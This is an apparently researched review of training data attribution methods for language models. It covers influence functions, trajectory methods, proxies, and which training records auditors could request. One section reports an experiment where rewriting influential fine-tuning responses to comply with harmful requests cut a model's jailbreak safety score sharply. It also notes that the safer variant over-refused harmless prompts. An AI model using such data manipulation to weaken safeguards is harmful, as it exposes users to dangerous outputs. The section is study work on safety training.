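For the questions that met this condition, Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million sentences with three final-weights methods. Gradient similarity ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is the method that EK-FAC refines. The researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct version, to cancel the effect of the words the two versions share. The table shows what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set, using the best attribution method for each row. BM25 is a standard text search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

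| What the model learned | Best attribution method | BM25 text search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

These figures are for the models trained on the most text. With less training text, the methods found reflexive pronouns significantly more often, while the other three features changed little. The reflexive result at 68 million tokens is hard to interpret because the filtered model was more accurate than the full one. Each model was trained with only one seed, so chance differences between the two runs may explain some of the questions that only the full model got right.

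BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, and subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for "himself". On facts, the same subtraction hurts BM25 because it leaves only the name of the answer, such as "France", and matches any sentence about it. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct version alone, BM25 improved substantially on facts. This comparison is more realistic, since someone tracing a real answer usually has no matching wrong version. Without the wrong version, the attribution methods lost accuracy on reflexives and on words that need a negative, but changed little elsewhere.

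Despite the low scores on facts, some of the top-ranked sentences counted as errors may have helped teach the fact. Among K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The scoring counted only sentences with both names as correct, but for less common names, the filter had also removed sentences with just one. Other results look more like mistakes. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues blame on scaling every gradient to the same length.

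K-FAC did best on all four grammatical features, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC made almost no difference. In a smaller test on the grammatical features, the average share of correct sentences was 56.1% with the correction and 55.9% without it. Hong and colleagues found a clear benefit in small networks, but they measured how well scores predicted the results of retraining, and that measure may be more sensitive to errors in curvature.

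The method of saving computation had a much larger effect on the scores. In one implementation, Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the query gradients as Grosse and colleagues had, using 16 queries per feature. The resulting scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from their other implementations, but the share of correct sentences was at most 6 percentage points below the best. So two versions of the same method can find relevant sentences about equally often but rank individual sentences differently.

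Sindlinger and colleagues left out trajectory methods. They acknowledged that SOURCE and MAGIC may match the effect of removing training data more closely, but judged that neither scales well to many queries. This is a strong reason for omitting MAGIC, which repeats its whole calculation for each query, but a weaker one for omitting SOURCE. They also didn't examine whether sentences seen early in training were harder to find than those seen late.

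### Tracing invented facts with checkpoints and without

Yu and colleagues included both families in a test for which they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the facts were new functions that always return the same value, and the queries used a format that appeared in no training document.

TracIn and SOURCE, the two methods that use checkpoints, never found more than 35% of the right documents, while EK-FAC found 45% to 70%. In another task, the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into queues, and no gradient-based method from either family found more than 32%.

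SOURCE's low score is surprising because averaging gradients over checkpoints should help with text the model has learned well. In this test, any such benefit was too small to make up for other problems.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to averaging over tokens, since only a few tokens in a document state the fact and the rest add noise. They tested Grad-Dot, the dot product of gradients at the final weights, with fifty documents per fact and many distractors that imitated the queries. It found 1% of the right documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%. Computing gradients from the log-odds instead of the usual loss raised it to 35% alone and to 100% when combined with the first change.

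In that case, the final weights contained enough information to find every document, but the standard calculation failed to extract it, so releasing checkpoints would not have addressed the problem. However, the facts were simple and the fine-tuning used a small LoRA adapter. The test also measured only whether a method could find the documents that state the fact, not how much the model would have changed without them.

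### Whether different methods agree

Which attribution method an outsider can run matters little if all methods give similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods with one another, without judging which was right. They fine-tuned seven Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

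Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap. None added up scores over checkpoints. One gradient method adjusted the gradients as the Adam optimizer would, and another corrected for curvature with a simpler formula than EK-FAC's. The results therefore can't show whether EK-FAC agrees with a trajectory method, but they show how much scores can differ between methods when none of them is a trajectory method.

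Rank correlations between gradient methods and embedding methods were negligible across models and datasets. More surprisingly, the curvature-corrected scores also had a negligible average rank correlation with the plain gradient scores, although both start from the same gradients. The correlations were considerably lower than those in an earlier study of BERT.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. For pairs of methods of the same kind, the predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate. For methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. They conclude that methods of the same kind can agree about the relative importance of individual documents even when their full rankings have little correlation.

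There is a less favourable explanation. For each query, the predictor multiplies the difference between two documents' scores by a single fitted number, which can be negative. It can therefore reach 75% accuracy when two methods order three-quarters of the pairs the same way, or when they order three-quarters of them the opposite way. If $c$ is the share of pairs in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation is

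$$\tau=2c-1$$

which gives 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Accurate predictions alongside an average correlation near zero therefore suggest that two methods agreed for some queries and reversed each other's order for others. A user with a single query wouldn't know which case applied.

Methods that all lack training records disagree with each other, so when one of them disagrees with a trajectory method, the training records may not be the reason. A low correlation between EK-FAC and SOURCE on a language model might come from the checkpoints, but also from differences in curvature, scaling or the treatment of tokens.

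### Early, middle and late documents in pretraining

Some questions about timing depend on the training run by definition. Wang and colleagues used data value embedding to estimate how much each batch of pretraining data affected the final model's loss on held-out text. They used the same Pythia-410M run on which they had tested the method's speed.

The average influence of a document was very high for a brief period at the start of training, when the loss was falling quickly. It then dropped and stayed low through the early and middle part of training. After that, it rose gradually, so later documents had more influence than earlier ones.

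Wang and colleagues attribute the opening peak to large gradients. The first batches change the weights a lot, and later gradients are too small to fully reverse the change. The influence of these batches falls sharply during training but remains above that of most later data. In the middle phase, gradients are smaller and more stable, and the model can learn the same things from the many batches that follow each document. The influence of documents near the end of training has little time to fade.

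These curves show influence divided by the learning rate, which makes batches from different points in training easier to compare. But a document's actual effect also depends on the learning rate. If the rate was still warming up, the first batches had less effect on the final model than the height of the peak suggests.

The estimates for the first batches are also the least certain, because the errors that Deng and colleagues found in such methods can build up over the whole run.

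Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the accuracy of those scores. While training Pythia-410M, they filled each batch with documents whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of a validation batch. Doing this only in the early and late phases, which made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the opening phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement. This is good evidence that the choice of data is especially important at the start, but weaker evidence about individual documents, because the experiment changed whole batches.

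Timing can also change which document ranks as most influential. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and used one of the training passages, about a military video game, as the query. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war ranked above the query passage itself, because the model had seen the query passage during the low-influence phase. After the second and third epochs, the query passage ranked first. An influence function ranked an apparently unrelated article on popular music second. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often timing changes the result.

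### Influence that changes sign

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly one example affected another in the model at each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues instead measured how much an example seen at one point in training affected the final model.

Lee and colleagues' Bayesian influence function avoids computing the Hessian. It samples many slightly different sets of weights around a checkpoint and records the losses $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ on two examples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, giving one example more weight in training should help with the other. The covariance of the two losses therefore measures how much one example helps with the other.

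This explains why influence might peak when a model is switching from one solution to another. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the sampled weights are close to the old solution and the rest are close to the new one. The covariance is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=C+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

where $C$ is the average covariance within each solution, and $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the falls in average loss on the two examples between the old solution and the new one. Suppose the new solution lowers one loss by 2.0 and the other by 0.5. Halfway through the switch, the last term is 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25. When 90% of the samples are still close to the old solution, it is only 0.09. If the new solution lowers one loss by 2.0 but raises the other by 0.5, the term is −0.25 at the halfway point. That can turn a helpful example into a harmful one.

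Lee and colleagues tested this in a small linear network that learns the properties of plants and animals, with broad distinctions learned before narrow ones. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the "dog" example improved performance on "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made performance on "sparrow" worse. Retraining without one example at a time produced the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when that period matched the estimated peak of the example's influence. This is direct evidence that influence can change sign, though in a very simple model.

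They then studied Pythia models at many public checkpoints and grouped tokens by their role in the text. One group contained tokens in repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", a model can use that to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Influence between such tokens began to change as early as training step 128, grew until about step 30,000, and then fell. Other researchers had found that the mechanism for completing these patterns forms and peaks at similar times in Pythia. Very early in training, training on opening brackets and similar marks improved predictions of closing ones, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

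The evidence for language models is less direct than for the small network. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the same kind of score was poor at predicting the results of retraining a 14-million-weight Pythia model. Its best LDS after a wide search over settings was 0.11, lower than the LDS for either EK-FAC or plain gradient similarity. Averaging over large groups of tokens should remove some of the noise, so the broad trends are more believable than any single score. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model and gave repeated patterns more weight at different times. Adding this weight when the mechanism was starting to form sped up its development much more than adding it earlier.

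### What the final weights could have shown about timing

A final-weights influence function couldn't have revealed the three phases that Wang and colleagues found, because it doesn't account for when a document appeared in training. If the batch order were known, one could roughly correct for fading, as in the calculation for a second training stage. That correction wouldn't recover the opening peak, which depends on gradients that were large only at the start.

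Someone can measure the changes over time that Lee and colleagues found without knowing the batch order or the optimizer state, by computing an ordinary influence function at each checkpoint and plotting the results. In their small network, damped influence functions showed changes similar to those in the Bayesian scores. A user with just the final checkpoint would see only the last point on each curve. An example that helped the model learn to recognise animals might then look harmful, because its later effect on finer distinctions has the opposite sign.

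Lee and colleagues point out that trajectory methods can hide this too. If a document helps early in training and harms later, a method that adds up its effects may give it a score near zero. That score is correct as a measure of the document's total effect on the final model, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which data the model first learned a skill from. For that purpose, separate scores from several checkpoints are more useful than even an accurate total.

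### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

The most practical check is to change the training data and see whether the model changes as predicted. Luo, Wang and colleagues did this for fine-tuning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

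They used four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage such refusals, the 2.5% that should most discourage them, and random sets of the same size. One of the encouraging examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that Alice is fictional. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight in training, or kept the questions and replaced the responses. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

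Deleting or doubling training examples mostly failed to produce the effects EK-FAC predicted. The results were inconsistent across models, often no better than for random examples, and sometimes the opposite of the prediction. Giving the examples other weights didn't produce a steady relationship between the weight and the effect.

Rewriting worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with refusals, the models declined unanswerable questions more often, and replacing them with direct answers had the opposite effect. Both changes were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples. Rewriting the encouraging examples often caused a large early change that later faded, while rewriting the discouraging ones could have an effect that kept growing.

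They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. With the data unchanged, the score was 0.792.

| Change to the selected examples | Examples that should encourage refusal | Examples that should discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
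| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

The scores after deletion and doubling are all within 0.03 of the original. Rewriting responses as refusals worked best on the examples that EK-FAC selected. But rewriting responses to comply with the requests did almost as much damage with random examples as with the encouraging ones, and more than with the discouraging ones. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, both selected sets did more damage than random examples, so the advantage of selection varied with the test. The safer model also refused many more harmless prompts, and its score on a test for this problem fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

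Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deleting an example, so these results count against using EK-FAC to predict what will happen if a developer removes data. They don't show that its ranking was wrong, because the true effect of removing 2.5% of the data may have been too small to see, especially if the remaining examples taught the same behaviour. The scores also predicted the probability of particular refusals, whereas the tests counted how often the model refused. The success of rewriting shows that EK-FAC found examples related to the behaviour, but it can't confirm the predicted effect of removing them, because a new response gives the example a different gradient.

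A trajectory method might have predicted the effects of the deletions better, and such methods are most accurate on short fine-tuning runs with a fixed data order. Comparing both methods on the same deletions would test this.

Experiments on models trained from scratch have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues (2026), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, studied 15 grammatical features, using training sets of at most about 100 million words. Removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain the feature lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful case, in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic language in Pythia-160M, trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity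 by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at ordinary language tasks.

The scores became more useful when Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens. They subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, and discouraged the model from learning those tokens during pretraining. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to 1 billion weights, with little loss of fluency. As in the tests with invented facts, most of the useful information was in a few tokens, and scoring whole documents hid it.

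### Past contribution and future value

Even a perfect account of what taught a model something wouldn't determine which data to train it on next. Matlin and colleagues make this point in arguing that developers should use attribution to guide pretraining. A document that was essential to learning a skill may have nothing left to teach, and another may have contributed little because the model didn't yet know enough to learn from it.

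They define the value of a change to the data by when it happens:

$$\Delta_f(a\mid\theta_t,w,B_t)$$

The value of a change $a$ is its effect on some measure of performance $f$, given the current weights $\theta_t$, the data mix $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. The encyclopedia article about Canberra might have had a high value near the start of training. Once the model gives "Canberra" a probability close to 1, another copy has almost no value. A detailed history of the city may now have a higher value, although it ranked low when the model had learned little about Australia.

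Final weights are therefore better suited to studying the effects of further training than to explaining the effects of past training. Someone who plans to continue training a released model can start from those weights and measure the value of new data directly with a short trial. Earlier checkpoints may help show which kinds of data were useful at which stage, but the decision about what data to add concerns the current model.

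Matlin and colleagues warn developers against simply repeating the documents with the highest scores. They recommend using attribution to suggest a property that made data useful, then testing that property on new data against methods of choosing data that need less compute, such as a text classifier. The test should count the compute spent on attribution. They report no experiments, so whether attribution would outperform those methods is still an open question.

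### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared EK-FAC and trajectory scores with retraining at pretraining scale. The closest comparison of both kinds of method on a language model is by Quirke and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2. Coalson and colleagues retrained models from scratch but used only EK-FAC to choose the data. Wang and colleagues applied a trajectory method to pretraining but didn't check those scores against retraining.

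Fine-tuning results could understate or overstate the advantage of trajectory methods in pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights and takes far more steps, usually with a single pass over the data, so batch order matters more. But a trajectory method's errors also have more steps in which to build up, and MAGIC's near-perfect scores came from much shorter runs.

A small version of the test would be feasible. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training one with 160 million weights on 500 million tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{17}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at about 30% of its peak speed would need roughly 27 minutes. The standard LDS design trains models on 100 random halves of the data, with five seeds each. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, this would take about 220 GPU-hours, not counting the compute for the attribution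 methods. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their experiments.

Such a test should use both the original seed and new ones, and set the influence function's damping to match the training schedule. The result would apply to a very small language model, but it would be the first to show how both families perform when a model trains on a single pass over its data.

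## Deciding which training records to request

Which records to request depends on the question. The weights and the corpus are enough to find out how a finished model would respond to more training, but finding out what a document contributed to that model requires additional records. Some of the most useful records are also the smallest.

### What each record adds and what it costs to store

Olmo 3 7B, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives realistic sizes for training records. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the first training stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists that stage's last checkpoint at step 1,413,814, so each step used about 4.2 million tokens. At four bytes per number, 7 billion weights take 28 gigabytes. AdamW's two running averages take another 56, so a full training state takes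 84 gigabytes.

| Record | Method it makes possible | Error it removes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates and number of steps | Influence function with damping matched to the run | Exaggerated influence in flat directions | 6 megabytes |
| Weights at the end of each stage | SOURCE with one segment per stage | Treating data from different stages as one dataset | 28 gigabytes per stage |
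| Six checkpoints | SOURCE with several segments, or TracIn | Judging a document only by its final gradient | 168 gigabytes |
| Final weights from ten seeds | Ensembling | Errors peculiar to one run | 280 gigabytes, plus nine more training runs |
| Batch order | Correction for how long ago the model saw a document | Treating early and late documents alike | 3 gigabytes or less |
| Optimizer states | Damping matched to Adam, and resumed training | Assuming plain SGD | 56 gigabytes per checkpoint |
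| Full state at every step | AdamW-influence without rerunning anything | Averaging over parts of the run | 119 petabytes |

The learning rate schedule should come first, because it sets the damping, takes almost no space and reveals nothing about the data. The request should also cover the optimizer's settings and each source's share of the data in each stage. For any model trained in stages, the weights from the end of each stage come next. Developers usually have these already, since each stage starts from the previous one's final weights.

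The batch order also takes little storage. If training sequences are 8,192 tokens long, the first stage contains about 724 million of them, and storing a four-byte number for each takes 2.9 gigabytes. A developer who generates the order from a seed can publish the seed and the code instead, as *SwaFlow* does. In a check of 170 sequences from eight points in training, *SwaFlow*'s tool listed documents whose tokens exactly matched those the models had read.

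A few checkpoints fit on one disk and are worth requesting, but the GPT-2 comparison with MAGIC suggests that they can't replace a complete record.

Optimizer states are most valuable for resuming training, which lets a researcher measure an effect instead of estimating it. Suppose a document appeared at the start of Olmo 3 7B's second stage, with two stages and 150 billion tokens left to train. Training through them takes roughly 5,900 GPU-hours on H100s at 30% of peak speed, compared with 240,000 for the whole run. The researcher would need to do this twice, with and without the document, because a rerun may not reproduce the original. Ai2 repeated OLMo 2 1B's early training to produce extra checkpoints (*OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*), and warns that results may differ slightly because training is not deterministic. The effect of one document could easily be smaller than such differences,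 so this approach suits groups of documents better.

Final weights from several training runs are the least practical records to request for a large model. In one small test, averaging over ten runs recovered much of the improvement from using checkpoints, but each extra run of this model would take another 240,000 GPU-hours. But some developers have already repeated a shorter stage of training. Ai2's *OLMo* repository includes three second-stage runs of OLMo 2 1B that differ in data order, so an outsider can average over them without training anything.

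### Substitutes for a model nobody can download

Even the final weights are unavailable for most commercial models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested what an outsider can do in that position. They assume that the outsider has the training data and consider five restricted cases:

| What the outsider has | Substitute |
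|---|---|
| The model's general design and its outputs, but not details such as the number of layers | Proxy of the same design, with or without distillation |
| The general design only | Proxy of the same design |
| The outputs only | Proxy of a guessed design, with or without distillation |
| Neither the design nor the outputs | Proxy of a guessed design |
| The full design, but no trained model | Untrained model of that design, or a public pretrained one |

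A proxy is a model that the outsider trains on the same data to stand in for the target. Distillation trains the proxy partly to match the target's output probabilities.

The targets were a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs, a six-layer transformer that generates music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores on each proxy and used them to predict the results of retraining the target on 50 random subsets of the data. The last column compares each LDS with the LDS of a proxy that has the same design as the target.

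| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Identical design | 1.00 | 0.324 | 100% |
| | Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 | 100% |
| | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 88% |
| | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 86% |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 65% |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 42% |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 31% |
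| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.054 | 17% |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 16% |
| Music transformer | Identical design | 1.00 | 0.458 | 100% |
| | Three layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 98% |
| | Nine layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 63% |
| GPT-2 | Identical design | 1.00 | 0.169 | 100% |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 97% |
| | TinyStories model | 0.03 | 0.104 | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy's design matters more than its size. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but ResNet-18, which is also a residual network, did worse than a plain convolutional one, and the music transformer scored more than a third lower with three extra layers. An outsider could similarly choose a poor proxy without noticing, because checking a proxy this way requires retraining the target.

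Distillation hardly helped. It raised the narrower ResNet's score from 0.284 to 0.312 and changed every other score by less than 0.02. Two models can give similar outputs but have different gradients, and the attribution uses the gradients. Access to a model's outputs therefore adds little once its design is known.

The scores in the "identical design" rows come from TRAK averaged over five or ten new models, each trained on half of the data, rather than from the target's own weights. The experiment therefore measures how well a proxy represents a training recipe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the LDS can't show whether a proxy reproduces the attribution for one particular trained model. So a proxy is reasonable for advising on the data for a developer's next model, but it is weak evidence about what a novelist's book contributed to the current one.

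For the last case, Zhang and colleagues computed scores on randomly initialised networks. An influence function, TracIn and TRAK all did better than chance both at predicting the results of retraining and at finding deliberately mislabelled examples. TRAK did best and improved with more networks, while a fourth method, representer point selection, was close to random.

They also scored the Wikipedia data with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The LDS was 0.182 before and 0.161 after. Fine-tuning on the 60% of training examples with the highest scores gave about the same loss with either set of scores, and a lower loss than fine-tuning on a random selection. A base model may therefore be able to score fine-tuning data about as well as the fine-tuned model can. However, both LDS values are low, and gradients from either model might mainly reflect that similar texts help each other. None of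 these experiments used EK-FAC.

Zhang and colleagues leave out cases where the data are secret, partly because they expect laws to make training data more transparent. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary isn't enough for attribution, which needs the documents themselves.

### Did a behaviour come from pretraining or post-training?

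Suppose a chat model tells users that a certain supplement cures migraines. An outside auditor has the weights of the chat model and its base model, along with the pretraining and post-training data.

The auditor should start by measuring the probability of the claim under the base model and the chat model. If it is 0.38 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model, the claim was already likely before post-training. If it is 0.02 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model, post-training lowered the loss on the claim from 3.91 to 0.92. A base model may give the claim a low probability only because it hasn't seen the chat format, so the auditor should try several phrasings, including plain text for the model to continue.

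This comparison shows when the claim became likely, but not which data made it likely. Post-training might have taught the claim, or it might have taught a confident style of answering that brings out something from pretraining. Separating these requires four models:

| | Post-training includes the suspect examples | Post-training leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining includes the suspect documents | 0.40 (the released model) | 0.05 |
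| Pretraining leaves them out | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In this invented case, removing the post-training examples lowers the probability by 0.35, and removing the pretraining documents lowers it by 0.36. These drops add up to 0.71, more than the 0.40 that needs explaining, because the claim depends on both sources. The auditor can say that both were necessary, but can't divide responsibility between them without choosing a rule such as the Shapley value.

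The auditor starts with only the top-left number. The other three need estimates or new training runs.

Attribution can suggest which post-training examples to suspect. The base and chat weights are checkpoints from the start and end of post-training, so the auditor can average each example's gradient over both. Pretraining documents are harder to score, because post-training has partly cancelled their effects on the weights. Without the post-training schedule, the auditor can't tell whether to discount these documents slightly or almost entirely.

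The most useful extra record is therefore the post-training configuration, which lists the learning rates, number of steps, batch order, optimizer settings and seed. It supplies the missing discount and lets the auditor repeat post-training from the base model without the suspect examples, which gives the top-right number. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1 billion tokens of post-training data, each run would take about 40 GPU-hours. Running ten seeds with the examples and ten without would take about 800 GPU-hours.

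With the configuration, the auditor has the highest of the three levels of access that Wei and colleagues distinguish, though only for post-training. If post-training included reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need the code that generated and graded the model's answers.

The auditor can't fill in the bottom row, because that would require pretraining again without the suspect documents. A much smaller proxy model of the same design could give a rough indication, but only if it is large enough to learn the claim. If the auditor's corpus covers only pretraining, the post-training examples are the first records to request.

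The auditor should also check that post-training started from the published base weights. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main published weights of OLMo 2 1B differ from the last checkpoint of the second-stage run they should have come from, and suggests this may affect performance at the start of post-training. For OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Ai2 averaged the weights of several second-stage runs, so no single run produced the published model. A document's effect on the averaged weights is the average of its effects on the separate runs, so a trajectory method has to score each run.

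### Reasons for withholding and for asking

Zhang and colleagues give commercial and security reasons why some companies expose nothing about systems such as financial risk models. Developers of language models probably have similar concerns, but those concerns are stronger for some training records than for others. Authors can learn from a published corpus that a developer used their work. Checkpoints from before post-training lack any safety training added later, and full training states would help a competitor continue the run. Releasing a learning rate schedule carries much less risk, so a developer with good reasons to keep the corpus private may still have little reason to withhold the schedule.

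Researchers want these records for more than attribution. Islam and Zaman argue that researchers need information about pretraining to investigate a model's behaviour and interpret its test results, since a benchmark score means little if the questions were in the training data. Ai2 says that releasing only the end result hides what others need to adapt a model, and that opening the whole process should increase trust. Complete records also let others check a developer's work. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the first two stages of Olmo 3 7B's training on Google's processors and matched the original on held-out data.

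Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same model families and found that disclosure fell in 11 pairs and rose in only six. The open-weight models in their audit met an average of 5.19 out of 24 criteria, compared with 16.07 for the open-source ones. The first Llama report listed named data sources with their proportions, but later Llama reports had no equivalent breakdown. However, 23 of the 27 open-weight releases disclosed corpus size. An outsider who knows the corpus size and the batch size can work out the number of steps, so the learning rate is the main value still missing for the damping.

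### Asking the developer to compute the scores

A developer could keep the records private and compute the scores itself. Outsiders would submit queries, and the developer would return the highest-ranked documents or, if the text is confidential, total scores for each source. This could let outsiders benefit from checkpoints and optimizer states that the developer would never publish. It would also spread the computation over many queries.

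The main difficulty is whether data suppliers can trust the developer's attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues describe suppliers who want to know how much their data contributed so that they can claim compensation. If the developer computes the scores, the company that owes the money also decides how much each supplier contributed. Even an honest developer can choose a poor damping value or score only part of the corpus, and the supplier would see only a low score.

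Before accepting queries, the developer could publish cryptographic hashes of its logs and checkpoints, which would reveal any later changes. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's systems could repeat a short fine-tuning run on random subsets of its data and compare the results with the scores. The developer should also report the method, its settings, the behaviour it measured and the documents it scored. But validating the scores on fine-tuning wouldn't validate them for pretraining, and the outsider would still have to trust that the developer ran the same code for both.

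### What current open releases provide

The older suites are still useful. Pythia has checkpoints from step 0 to 143,000, closely spaced at the start, and public tools can rebuild its batches. For the original OLMo, Ai2 published data-order files and a tool that shows the exact tokens in any batch. OLMo 2 added checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, along with configurations and logs.

Several releases from 2026 go further in different ways. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights as a modern successor to Pythia. They come with 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) reports that the training states include the optimizer state, but that Ai2 released no post-trained models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe larger models with separate weights for each post-training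 stage.

| Release | Records from pretraining | Records from post-training | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Checkpoints and batch order | None | An old design that scores around chance on a standard knowledge test |
| OLMo 2 | Checkpoints, data files, configurations and logs | Instruction-tuned models and some checkpoints | The 7B and 13B base models are averages of several runs |
| Olmo 3 | Checkpoints from three stages, the training tokens and logs | Separate models after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | The 32B base model is an average, but the 7B isn't |
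| Olmicro | Full training states, data, code and logs | None | Can't answer questions about post-training |
| SwaFlow | Full training states and batch order | Final instruction-tuned models | Most of the models aren't ordinary language models |
| Apertus 1.5 | Major checkpoints, data and code | One set of weights per stage, plus data | Users must accept a use policy to download the models |
| Instella-MoE | Weights from each stage, configurations, data mixtures and code | Weights from each stage | Weights come from stages, not from many points within them |

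An auditor studying how a behaviour passes from pretraining to post-training should probably start with Olmo 3 7B, which has unaveraged weights from each stage and the base model's training tokens. Olmicro and SwaFlow are better for tests that resume training. SwaFlow's saved states omit the random-number state used to generate the noise its main models train on, so a resumed run draws different noise. Its ordinary language models train on clean text, so they avoid this problem, though different hardware can still change the results slightly.

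Some university groups can also afford to pretrain Olmicro's smallest model repeatedly. Ai2 says pretraining it takes about a day on one machine with eight B300 processors. Training it on 100 random halves of the data, with one seed each, would therefore take about 50 days on that machine.
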